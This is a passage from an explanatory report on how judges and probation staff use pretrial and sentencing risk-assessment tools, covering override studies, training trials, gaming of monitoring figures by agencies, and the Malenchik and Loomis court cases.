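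The second reading is mostly right about the number of people in jail. Kentucky's judges mostly did not follow the tool's recommendations to release people. When the state later released some people automatically, the rate of release on recognizance rose by 50 percentage points among those eligible. The simulation for Virginia also suggests that judges would have jailed fewer people if they had followed the tool.

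But better compliance does not always mean fewer people in jail. When the Dane County judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation, the recommendation was usually harsher. Following the PSA strictly would have led to more cash bail there, and the judge's freedom to override it was keeping people out of jail. How compliance affects the number of people in jail depends on where officials set the cut-offs.

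The evidence on decision quality favours the first reading. The Dane County judge's decisions already matched most of the PSA's recommendations when the judge had not seen them, and bringing the decisions closer to the recommendations produced no detectable improvement. When the researchers compared the two directly, the PSA's recommendations were not clearly better than the judge's decisions. In Virginia, judges did act on the scores for a time, but reoffending did not measurably fall.

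The PSA is a simple points scale, so a better predictor might still help. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation found large potential gains from a machine-learning model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the model's advantage was greatest among high-risk defendants, whom judges often released if the current charge was minor. Courts have not tested whether these gains hold in practice, and judges would still share only some of the goals the model was designed to serve, as in Virginia.

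### Is there any sign of automation bias?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence for critics' common worry that judges will defer to a risk score without thinking. In every field study they reviewed, judges often overrode recommendations, and in Virginia the tool's influence shrank over time. If judges had been using the scores as a shortcut, they should have relied on them more as they became familiar with the tool.

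Frequent overrides suggest that judges don't defer to the tool wholesale, but they don't rule out automation bias, because judges may still trust wrong recommendations in particular cases. In Dane County, the judge changed about 50 decisions to match the report, and overall accuracy did not detectably improve. The most likely explanation is that some of those changes corrected mistakes and others introduced them. A person who received cash bail because of a wrong recommendation was harmed by automation bias, even if someone else benefited from a correct one. The trial is too small to measure how often this happened.

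The results may also not carry over to other decision-makers. Judges are independent, hear from lawyers on both sides and are used to disagreeing with officials. The immigration officers described earlier almost never overrode recommendations to detain but rejected most recommendations to release, so neither a general trust in machines nor a general distrust of them can explain their decisions. The recommendations that judges neglected in Kentucky were also for release. The same judges might have resisted much less if the tool had mostly recommended detention.

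## Why do judges depart from recommendations, and are they right to?

Most judges say they usually follow risk tools. In a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, summarised in Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with a pretrial tool's scores, and 79% said their decisions always or often matched its recommendations.

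Court records from some places show much less agreement. Kentucky's judges followed at most 39% of the recommendations to release people without money bail. *Judging Risk* cites a federal court finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, went against the pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. The surveyed judges may have worked in courts that follow recommendations more often. They may also have been thinking of the many easy cases, where the tool recommends what a judge would have done anyway.

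### What judges say about the scores

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings there, and found that they used risk scores selectively. The judges had to get through long lists of cases, protect the public and impose the least restrictive conditions, all under public scrutiny. They cited the scores to justify harsh decisions that eased these pressures.

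The charge also mattered, according to *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (techyes, 2024), a news account of the interviews. When judges thought a minor charge had more to do with poverty or addiction than with public safety, they often deferred to the score, because a mistake would do their reputations little harm. They were more sceptical of the score in cases of rape or domestic violence. They thought the tool handled some of these crimes badly, since a person with little record could still be dangerous to a partner. They were also afraid of releasing someone who then hurt somebody, which one judge called "your worst nightmare".

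For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges who used the PSA in three jurisdictions. The judges struggled to reconcile its statistical score with what they were trying to learn about a defendant's life. They used the criminal record, especially any past violence, to decide how blameworthy the person was. The paper recommends using the PSA as a check on a judge's first impressions, but the interviews did not test whether it works as one.

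In Virginia, a strong majority of the judges surveyed for *Judging Risk* agreed that sentences for people eligible for the state's tool should take the risk of reoffending into account. A strong majority also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment, so some may have departed from a recommendation because they had nowhere else to send the person. A sizeable minority disliked the idea of using risk assessment in sentencing. One judge reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Some judges were not fully aware that the tool was available, which is understandable, since the state had given them almost no training on it.

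### Which reasons could improve a decision?

Some judges accept the tool's prediction but depart from its recommendation because they have aims other than reducing risk. Whether the law allows this depends on the stage of the case. Judges may consider blame at sentencing, so Virginia's judges could lawfully be more lenient towards young people than the tool advised. At a bail hearing the defendant is still legally innocent, and some places allow judges to consider only the chance that the defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. Judges in those places cannot lawfully detain people because they seem blameworthy.

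Judges may also have information that the tool lacks, or interpret the same fact differently. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* that magistrates in Harris County sometimes released people who had a pending felony case, reasoning that the pending case would ensure punishment for any new offence. These magistrates counted the pending case in the person's favour, whereas the PSA adds risk points for a pending charge. Past cases could show which view predicts better.

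General distrust of the tool is a weaker reason to depart from a recommendation, because it has nothing to do with the case at hand. Esthappan describes earlier research in a southern county where judges saw risk scores as a form of oversight that eroded their professional skill, and in effect ignored the scores. Judges who do this also miss the recommendations that are sound.

Elections offer a way to test whether fear of blame affects how judges use recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Judges might become harsher before an election even without a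 tool, so the result does not prove that the recommendation itself mattered, but a change in what judges knew about defendants would not explain it. Most studies treat a judge's willingness to follow a tool as a fixed trait, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) points out, and this finding casts doubt on that assumption.

Habit probably explains many departures too. Manchanda and colleagues studied 22,361 bail cases in which Harris County magistrates either granted a personal bond, which lets someone leave jail without paying, or required cash. They tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, a short series of questions about facts such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree matched at least 85% of the decisions.

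This is less impressive than it sounds, because the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always refused would have been right nearly as often on average. The researchers had also excluded the decisions that none of their good models could explain. Still, most magistrates seem to have had fairly settled rules, which differed from one magistrate to another. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Magistrates like these would depart from a tool wherever its rule differed from theirs, often without having noticed anything unusual about the defendant.

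### Why are departures hard to grade?

Because of the selective label problem described earlier, an evaluator can see the results of lenient overrides but not of harsh ones, which can make an evaluation almost uninformative. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied what share of 62 bail judges did worse than the tool. They first assumed that every detained person would have stayed out of trouble if released, and then that none would have. Between these two extremes, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

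Judges can also override a tool without disagreeing with its predictions. A strict judge might rank defendants exactly as the tool does but detain the riskiest 30% instead of the 15% the tool recommends. Some people might object to that policy, but a fair test of overrides has to distinguish it from poor prediction.

### Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scores defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and, separately, on their risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with a new-arrest score of 6, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, so they were not generally harsher than the tool.

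To allow for differences in strictness, the researchers move the tool's cut-off until it would release the same share of people as the judge. They then calculate:

*judge's effect = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate among people the tool would have released*

In an invented example, a judge releases 80 out of 100 people, and 12 of them (15%) miss court or are arrested again. The tool, adjusted to release the same number, would have chosen many of the same people, and 10 of its 80 (12.5%) would have missed court or been arrested again. The judge's effect is the difference, +2.5 percentage points, which means the judge chose worse than the tool. A judge who was stricter than the tool but ranked people the same way would have released the same 80 people as the adjusted tool, so the effect would be zero.

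Some of the tool's 80 were in jail because the judge detained them, so the researchers have to estimate how they would have behaved if released. They can do this because the court runs day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so people arrested at about the same time are assigned to judges almost at random.

The researchers estimate the misconduct rate if everyone whose score is low enough for the tool to release them were released. Suppose that judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct among 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it among 13%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate for the whole group. It applies to every judge because the judges hear similar cases. The line usually does not have to extend far, since at the lower scores at least one judge generally released everybody. The researchers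 repeat this at many cut-offs to match each judge's release rate.

### Nine in ten judges did worse

By this measure, 90% of the judges (with a standard error of about six points) did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, the people they released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than that of the people the tool would have released. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, and the published abstract still gives the 90% and 10% figures.

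The method compares a judge's whole pattern of releases with the tool's, so it does not show that 90% of overrides were mistakes. A judge with a poor overall result may have made many good individual decisions.

The working paper also claims that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. It depends on an estimate that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9% among the people judges did release. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that those they detained would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%, making them safer on average than those released. But an error of two percentage points in the 14.7% estimate would change the 9% figure by about 12 points.

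Releasing everyone would also have increased total misconduct, despite the lower rate, because more people would have been free. By the same figures, 147 of every 1,000 defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, instead of 132.

The main result holds up better. Judges might have cared more about violence than about missed hearings, so the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. Luck alone doesn't explain the differences between judges, because a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted those in the second fairly well (a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for noise). A more elaborate machine-learning model lowered the misconduct rate by only another 0.4 percentage points on average, so the simple points scale already captured most of the available gain.

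The judge in Dane County, by contrast, set less unnecessary cash bail than the PSA would have on its own. The two results are compatible because the Dane County study compared the judge with the PSA's actual recommendations, which were stricter than the judge's decisions, while the mid-Atlantic study matched the tool to each judge's release rate. Dane County's results also come from a single judge, who might have been among the better ones.

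### What did the better judges do differently?

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a stronger and a weaker group and found that both overrode the tool about equally often, and for people with similar scores and records. The stronger judges therefore did not do better by deferring to the tool more often. Experience, party, race, sex and legal training did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

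The division is rough. The researchers put a judge in the stronger group if the estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90%, so some members probably did not beat it. The groups still behaved quite differently:

| | Stronger judges | Weaker judges |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct, compared with the tool at the same release rate | 1.5 points lower | 3.5 points higher |
| Change in release rate just after police arrested an unrelated defendant, free before trial, for a serious violent crime | Up 0.2 points (not significant) | Down 5.6 points |
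| Use of money bail at the same risk score | Lower | Higher by 9.9 points |
| Use of drug and alcohol conditions | Higher by 9.3 points | Lower |
| Use of pretrial supervision | Higher by 12.8 points | Lower |

Judges' reaction to another defendant's arrest for a violent crime is the clearest case of a bad reason for an override. The arrest gives a judge almost no information about the person now in court, and that judge had usually not released the other defendant. Yet judges as a whole released fewer people over the next few shifts, mostly by detaining people whom the tool recommended releasing. Release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and hardly changed for white ones. The misconduct rate among those released did not measurably fall, and judges returned to their usual release decisions within four shifts.

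Weaker judges also gave weight to the wrong details in the pretrial report. Compared with stronger judges, they were much less likely to release someone with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact was particularly predictive. They were more likely to release people when the report noted aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, substance use and financial resources when deciding on money bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic facts, mainly race.

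These differences explain surprisingly little of the stronger judges' success. When the researchers predicted those judges' decisions from the information coded from the reports, the predicted decisions were only about as good as the tool's. The judges' real decisions were better, so they were using something else. This is odd, because judges in this city generally decided from the report, before the hearing. Perhaps they noticed details in the charge descriptions that the researchers had not coded.

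Alternatively, the stronger judges may have been better at lowering risk than at predicting it. A defendant who gets drug treatment or regular supervision may be less likely to miss court. If so, some of these judges' apparent skill in choosing whom to release may be skill in choosing conditions, which other judges could copy more easily.

### What happens when judges follow more release recommendations?

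*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared judges by how often they followed recommendations to release. It found that 15% of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges often departed from recommendations because they weighed the criminal record and the seriousness of the charge more heavily against defendants than the tool did. A judge's area, age and earlier occupation helped predict adherence, but the factors the researchers observed left half of the variation unexplained.

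Judges who most often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many people as those who followed them least. Yet recidivism rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more. The researchers conclude that if the least compliant judges followed the tool more often, more people could be released without reducing public safety.

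These results make it hard to defend the extra detentions as a protection for the public, but the results depend on a fair comparison between judges. If the most compliant judges worked in areas with safer defendants, they could release more people without a rise in recidivism, and the strict judges might not get the same result by releasing more. The findings also don't show that every departure was useless. Some of the extra detentions may have prevented crimes, while others may have led to later offending because people lost their jobs.

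Departures also harm some groups more than others. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), a study of Kentucky, found that judges departed from recommendations to release defendants without money bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. The difference was clearest among defendants rated moderate risk. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

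Black defendants could have faced more serious charges within the same level, but a judge would need some such difference to justify treating the same "moderate" rating differently. The mid-Atlantic study adds to the suspicion, because the same judges who reacted to an unrelated crime by detaining more non-white defendants gained no measurable accuracy. However, about a third of the judges in that city produced smaller racial disparities than the tool among defendants who would have behaved alike, so overrides can reduce a disparity as well as widen it. These judges also tended to be more accurate than their colleagues.

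### The case for letting judges depart

A risk tool is limited by its data, and the people who would notice an error are usually in the courtroom. In Harris County, between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions fitted none of Manchanda and colleagues' good models. When the researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions, every one involved an error in the data or forms, charges elsewhere that the county's data lacked, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the data did not contain. A risk tool that relied on the same database would have missed the same facts. These findings suggest that many decisions that look arbitrary in a database have an ordinary explanation, though they don't prove that the magistrates decided correctly.

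Some evidence from child protection suggests that staff can catch such errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a hotline where a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

Grimon and Mills (2026, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial at another agency, where teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of later entering foster care. With the tool, the teams investigated no more families overall, but hospital admissions for injuries among the children fell by 21%. The teams did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with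 the tool probably did better than the tool would have alone.

That trial had an advantage over bail studies because hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family. But its teams discussed each family together, had recent allegations that the tool did not use, and knew what the tool's inputs were, whereas a bail judge may have only a few minutes alone with a report.

Another defence of judges is that they may have goals a study does not measure (the omitted payoff problem described earlier). Angelova and colleagues treat every detention as equally harmful, so they would count it as poor prediction if a judge released a parent of two instead of a slightly safer defendant with no dependants. By law, judges in the mid-Atlantic city should consider such facts only where they bear on risk, so this defence does not fully excuse them. It could excuse judges elsewhere,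 and it is often a good defence at sentencing.

The defence has limits even where the law allows it. It covers a judge who knowingly accepts a little more risk for a reason he or she would state in public, but not one who detains people because of an unrelated crime or treats the same score differently for Black and white defendants.

### When do departures help?

Departures seem most likely to help when a judge knows a specific, relevant fact about the defendant that the tool lacks. The simplest example is a wrong entry in the record. Another is a threat to a particular victim, and the mid-Atlantic judges who gave this too little weight did worse. It also helps if the judge knows what the score already includes, because a judge who departs over a long criminal record is usually counting it twice. The RAND study suggests that this is common.

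Time and discussion may also matter. In the child-protection trial, the gains were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where workers expressed uncertainty, and the tool improved equity more in larger teams. Nobody has shown that judges would benefit in the same way, but a court could try giving longer hearings to defendants whom the tool recommends detaining.

A court can more easily restrict the reasons for overrides than the judges who may make them. Angelova and colleagues' results seem to favour letting the best judges override freely and restricting the rest, since a rule that bound everyone would waste the skill of the best tenth. But this would be hard to do fairly. Even with more than 37,000 cases, their estimates were generally too imprecise to identify how well any individual judge performed, and most courts have far less data. A court could instead ask for a fact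 that is missing from the score or wrong in the record, and refuse to accept "criminal history" or "seriousness of the charge" alone where the tool has already counted them. Judges could still invent an acceptable reason for a decision they had made on other grounds, but a defence lawyer can check a named fact and dispute it at the hearing.

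## Do training and monitoring change how a tool is used?

A judge can't name a fact that the score leaves out without knowing what the score includes, and the judges interviewed in Pennsylvania knew very little about their sentencing tool. Training is the usual remedy, and it can have three quite different aims:

- scoring, so that staff who see the same facts enter the same answers
- understanding, so that judges and officers know what a score means
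- departing, so that they know when to set the score aside

Most of the research concerns scoring, and the evidence on understanding is thin. In the study of eight judges described earlier, a longer introduction to counterfactual explanations did not stop judges from misreading them. No good trial seems to have tested whether training helps people depart from a tool in the right cases.

### Do trained staff give the same scores?

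The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) covers ten areas linked to reoffending. Staff score it from an interview, so two officers could easily give the same person different scores. Researchers usually test for this by having several people score the same case and comparing their answers. In 2004, *Assessing the Inter-Rater Agreement of the Level of Service Inventory Revised (LSI-R)* used this test with 167 people training to use the tool, who scored written cases. Written cases can show whether people interpret the scoring rules the same way, but they leave out the interview, where one officer may ask a question that another forgets.

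Researchers rarely measure agreement between scorers. A policy brief from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency, cites a 2013 review by Desmarais and Singh in which fewer than 4% of studies had done so.

*An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy* (2018) found adequate to strong agreement among trained staff who scored a later version of the tool. Because all of them had training, the result doesn't show how much the training contributed to the agreement.

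The 2018 study also looked at accuracy, which is different from agreement. If a Virginia supervisor taught a whole office the mistaken 30-hour rule for employment, the officers would agree perfectly because they would all be making the same error.

One proposed standard is for two trained staff to score at least 100 people independently. The agency should delete any question on which they agree less than 80% of the time, and it shouldn't use the tool at all unless agreement reaches 90%. For some questions, 80% is a low bar. Suppose one person in ten has a history of violence, and two officers each answer "yes" for a random tenth of the cases without reading the files. They will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often use a measure called Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

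*kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

For these two officers, kappa is zero.

Poor agreement also limits how well a tool can predict. If the scoring errors are random, then:

*observed correlation with reoffending = correlation under perfect scoring × √reliability*

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.64, a correlation of 0.25 falls to 0.20. Better training could therefore make a tool noticeably more accurate in an agency where scoring is poor, but would add little where staff already agree.

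It is hard to show that training makes a tool's scores more accurate in practice. An agency could check whether scores predict reoffending better when the officer has more training or experience, but experienced officers may also handle different kinds of people. The Level of Service tools are more accurate in some regions than in others. Differences in staff training are one possible reason, but regions may also differ in how they record new offences.

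### Virginia's experiment with the Praxis

In Virginia, researchers assigned training at random. Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance (2015), in *Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines*, studied the 29 pretrial agencies that the state had at the time. The agencies already used an earlier version of the VPRAI with five risk levels, but they had no decision matrix, so officers used their own judgement to turn a risk level into a recommendation. The researchers divided the agencies into four groups:

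| Group | Praxis matrix, with training and support | Training in supervision techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No |
| Praxis only | Yes | No |
| Supervision only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

Agencies in the two Praxis groups received the matrix, staff training, quarterly visits and monthly progress checks. The project also held training events for other people in the local justice system. The supervision training taught officers to use their meetings with defendants to encourage better behaviour, not only to check that they were obeying their conditions. It included classroom sessions, individual coaching and direct observation. The new practices were fully in place for a year from July 2013.

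| | Agencies without the Praxis | Agencies with the Praxis |
|---|---|---|
| Officers recommended release | 23.9% | 37.6% |
| Judges granted release | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Supervision level matched the Praxis | 36% | 84% |

For every 1,000 defendants, officers in the Praxis agencies recommended about 137 more people for release at the first hearing with no money to pay up front, and judges released about 56 more on those terms.

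Judges in both sets of agencies turned down most of the officers' release recommendations. Based on the published counts, judges granted release in 29% of cases where the officer recommended it and 4% where the officer did not.

Other accounts of the study make the effects sound larger. Arnold Ventures (2015), which helped fund it, reported that officers with the Praxis were 2.3 times more likely to recommend release. Rose (2018), in *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) & Praxis Overview*, told a state working group that judges released defendants 1.9 times more often. Both figures are odds ratios from the original report, adjusted for differences between cases. An odds ratio exaggerates the difference if people read it as a ratio of percentages. In plain percentages, officers were 57% more likely to recommend release and judges were 63% more likely to grant it, which are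 still large effects.

Officers in the agencies that used the Praxis matrix followed it in 80% of cases, and when they departed from it, they made a harsher recommendation 96% of the time. They followed it more often in agencies that had only the Praxis (85%) than in those that also had the supervision training (76%), perhaps because staff struggled to learn two new systems at once. But each group had only about seven agencies, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

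### How much of the effect came from training?

The study can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the matrix, because no agency received one without the other. Officers might have changed their recommendations just as much if the state had only sent them the matrix and a manual. To isolate the effect of training, a state could give every agency the matrix and randomly choose which ones also get the course.

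Even among cases with the same officer recommendation, risk level and type of charge, the odds of release were about 1.4 times as high in the Praxis agencies as in the others. The training events might have persuaded some judges directly, or the judges in those places might have been more lenient from the start.

Random assignment doesn't rule out that second explanation when there are only 29 agencies. The agencies with the Praxis handled just 37% of the cases, so the two groups differed considerably in size. The statistical models adjusted for each defendant's risk level, charge, race, sex and age, but not for the agency, which makes the results look more certain than they are. VanNostrand also helped design the Praxis, so an independent replication would be valuable.

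The evidence on defendants' behaviour is weaker. Rose reports that supervised defendants in the Praxis agencies were 1.3 times less likely to miss court or have a new arrest. But the matrix had changed whom officers recommended for release, so these defendants may have been lower risk to begin with. The supervision training appeared to reduce missed hearings, but that finding comes from comparing trained staff who reported using the techniques with everyone else. The more motivated officers might have had better results even without the training.

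### Staff who complete the tool but don't follow it

The Virginia study measured whether officers followed the matrix, but not how honestly they filled in the tool. Miller and Maloney (2013), in *Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools*, looked at both in a national survey of frontline staff who supervise people in the community. They focused on those required to complete a tool and base decisions on it.

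Miller and Maloney used latent class analysis to group the staff they surveyed by patterns in their answers. About half were "substantive" compliers, who completed the tool carefully and honestly and tended to use the result. The other half complied only formally. They filled in the form but often made decisions that didn't match it, and some manipulated the information they entered. The true share of formal compliers may be higher, since people don't always admit to such behavior in a survey.

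Researchers found a similar pattern in two adult probation settings, where officers nearly always completed the tool but rarely linked its scores to their main supervision decisions. A manager who checked only whether forms were completed would have missed this gap.

In the national survey, training and monitoring were associated with better compliance. So were a belief in risk tools, a sense that the agency treated its staff fairly, and an agency that showed confidence in its own tool. These are correlations, and an agency that trains and monitors its staff well may be better run in other ways. Staff who already like the tool may also get more out of the training.

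Miller and Maloney (2020), in *Facilitators of Practitioner Adherence to a Risk/Need Assessment Tool*, later surveyed juvenile probation officers in Pennsylvania, several years after the state introduced a youth version of the Level of Service tools. Leadership and office climate consistently mattered, mostly because they affected other things that encouraged adherence. Officers' attitudes also mattered, and checks on the quality of their decisions predicted adherence, but only on some measures. A training course or an audit probably won't achieve much in an agency with poor managers.

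### How could people game the monitoring?

The Partnership on AI wanted jurisdictions to keep evaluating and auditing their tools after adopting them. Monitoring usually means publishing or reviewing a few figures, and people can often improve a figure without improving decisions.

The adherence rate is the simplest figure to publish. A county could raise its rate immediately by moving the cut-off in its matrix to match what its judges already do. An officer could raise it by changing a borderline answer until the tool agreed with the decision he wanted. Central scoring like Kentucky's makes it harder to change answers this way. Elsewhere, an auditor could rescore a random sample of cases from the original records, though this wouldn't catch a false answer about an interview.

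Decisions can also appear to follow a tool's scores when nobody used the tool. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *A Statewide Focus on Pretrial Data* describes a Virginia database of every pretrial decision, which the state's sentencing commission analyses each year. People with higher PSA scores were more likely to be detained. But Virginia was only piloting the PSA in selected places, so most judges probably never saw the scores.

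Guidance on juvenile detention in the United States often sets a target for overrides, so that a high rate prompts a review. Staff can meet the target by expressing disagreement through notes or the tool's inputs instead of overrides, as they could under Virginia's 15% cap. Managers can also change what counts as an override. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, staff override the tool in 100 and a local policy requires detention in another 150 where the tool recommended release. The override rate is 10% if the agency leaves out the policy cases and 25% if it includes them.

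California's SB 36, a 2019 law, requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools regularly and publish the results. It also requires the state's Judicial Council to report on release outcomes and possible bias. Public reports are harder to manipulate than internal ones because outsiders can question them. But under any law of this kind, the figures depend heavily on how agencies define and group them. An agency might count a bail order as a release even if the person can't pay, or combine the figures for several courts so that the average hides the strictest one.

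A court could also send each judge a private report on his or her misconduct rate, the share of released people who miss court or are arrested again. The easiest way to lower that rate is to release fewer people. Suppose a judge releases 80 people and 12 of them (15%) miss court or are arrested again. If the judge had detained ten of the 80, including four of those 12, the rate would have been 8 out of 70 (11%), but the other six would have been jailed even though they would not have missed court or been arrested again. A better report would show the release rate beside the misconduct rate and compare judges who hear similar cases.

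Judges might not learn much even from a fair report. A single judge's results are usually too imprecise to show how well that judge performs, and feedback on outcomes did not reliably help the participants in Green and Chen's experiment.

No good trial seems to show that any of these schemes improves decisions. A state could run such a trial fairly cheaply by sending reports to a random half of its judges and comparing the two halves on measures the reports don't mention.

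### What can't a one-session experiment show?

Most experiments on displays and explanations last a single session, whereas a judge may use the same tool for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool.

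Here is an invented example of what the other trials could miss. A year into a trial, researchers compare four groups of judges who hear similar cases:

| Judges' experience of the tool | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had it | 70% |
| See it for the first time | 74% |
| Have had it all year | 71% |
| Had it all year and have just lost it | 68% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, which in this example would be:

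- The immediate effect is +4 points (74 − 70), the benefit of seeing the tool for the first time.
- The habituation effect is −3 points (71 − 74), the change that comes from regular use.
- The global effect is +1 point (71 − 70), the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect is −2 points (68 − 70), which suggests that judges have become worse at deciding without help.

A one-session experiment would find roughly the four-point benefit and miss everything else.

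Knowing how a tool's effects change over time would help an agency decide what training to offer. If a tool does harm at first but helps later, users should practise on realistic cases before they decide real ones. If the benefit fades, the agency could try refresher sessions, or show the tool only in the cases where it helps most. It would also need to interview users to find out whether the benefit faded because they trust the tool too much or because they have started to ignore it.

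Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. Researchers randomly assign some decision-makers to have the tool throughout and some never to have it. Others start using it at different dates, and the rest lose it at different dates. At each date, the trial contains all four groups in the table.

This design could have helped explain why Kentucky's early gains faded. Judges might have tired of the recommendations, or something else might have changed, such as the mix of cases. If judges who first received the recommendations in the third year had responded as strongly as other judges did in the first year, the fading would probably have come from repeated use.

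Randomising cases, as in Dane County, doesn't solve the problem, because the same judge has the tool in some cases and not in others. Suppose that judges who always have a tool gradually come to agree with it 20 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. If the tool is right 70% of the time, this habit raises their accuracy by 8 points (0.20 × (0.70 − 0.30)). In a long trial where judges see the tool in half their cases, only about half of the habit develops, so the trial misses about 4 of the 8 points. Wang and Baiocchi note that the Dane County researchers' test for such effects may have been too weak to detect them.

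The main drawback of the double wedge is that it needs many decision-makers. Wang and Baiocchi simulated users who grow more inclined to agree with a tool. When regular use raised agreement by 20 points, the design needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising cases did. When regular use raised agreement by only 5 points, the design needed about 3,700. Few court systems have that many bail judges. A large probation service might have enough officers, but officers who share an office influence each other, so researchers might have to randomise whole offices. A smaller state would do better to give the tool to a random half of its judges and follow both halves for several years. This would show whether the benefit lasts, but it wouldn't explain why.

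## Do legal duties of human oversight work?

The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores at sentencing before anyone had run a randomised trial of how judges use them. Both courts found the scores acceptable because a judge could always give them less weight or ignore them. Legislators and agencies in many countries similarly allow a tool as long as a human has the final say. Human oversight protects people from the tool's mistakes only if the human can tell when the tool is wrong.

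### Indiana treats the score as a supplement

Anthony Malenchik was 20 when an Indiana judge sentenced him for receiving stolen property and for being a habitual offender. Probation staff had scored him at 41 on the LSI-R, which put him in a high-risk category, and a separate questionnaire suggested he was probably dependent on alcohol or drugs. The judge mentioned both results twice and gave him six years, two of them suspended.

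In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), a unanimous Indiana Supreme Court upheld Malenchik's sentence in an opinion by Justice Dickson. Under the ruling, an assessment score is not an aggravating or mitigating circumstance and may not determine the total length of a sentence. But a judge may use it to decide how the person serves that sentence, including whether to suspend part of it, how to design probation and what treatment to order.

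Despite this distinction, a risk score can still affect how long someone spends in prison. If a high score persuades a judge to suspend two years of a six-year sentence instead of four, the total is still six years, but the person may spend two more years in prison.

Later research suggests that the ruling took too little account of the risk of double counting. An LSI-R score reflects facts, such as criminal history, that the judge also sees separately. Dickson did not object to this, because sentencing evidence often repeats the same facts. A judge can see a fact twice without giving it extra weight, but the studies of probation officers and online participants described earlier suggest that people who have a score often count the facts behind it again.

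Malenchik also complained that defence lawyers did not receive the scoring sheets before the hearing. The court replied that defendants get a copy of the presentence report and can dispute the results in it. That may not be enough for the LSI-R, because many of its answers are officers' opinions about whether part of a person's life needs improvement. A lawyer who sees only the scores can't tell which opinions to challenge.

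Appeal courts also find it hard to check how much weight a judge gave a score. In Malenchik's case, the trial transcript lacked punctuation in a key passage, so the Supreme Court couldn't tell whether the judge had cited the scores as evidence of high risk or as a guide to treatment. It still concluded that the judge had not treated them as an independent reason for a longer sentence, because the judge had given many other reasons, including Malenchik's record and dishonesty.

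### Wisconsin adds written warnings

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His presentence report included a COMPAS chart that rated him high risk on all three scales. It also carried a warning that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited the tool, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation.

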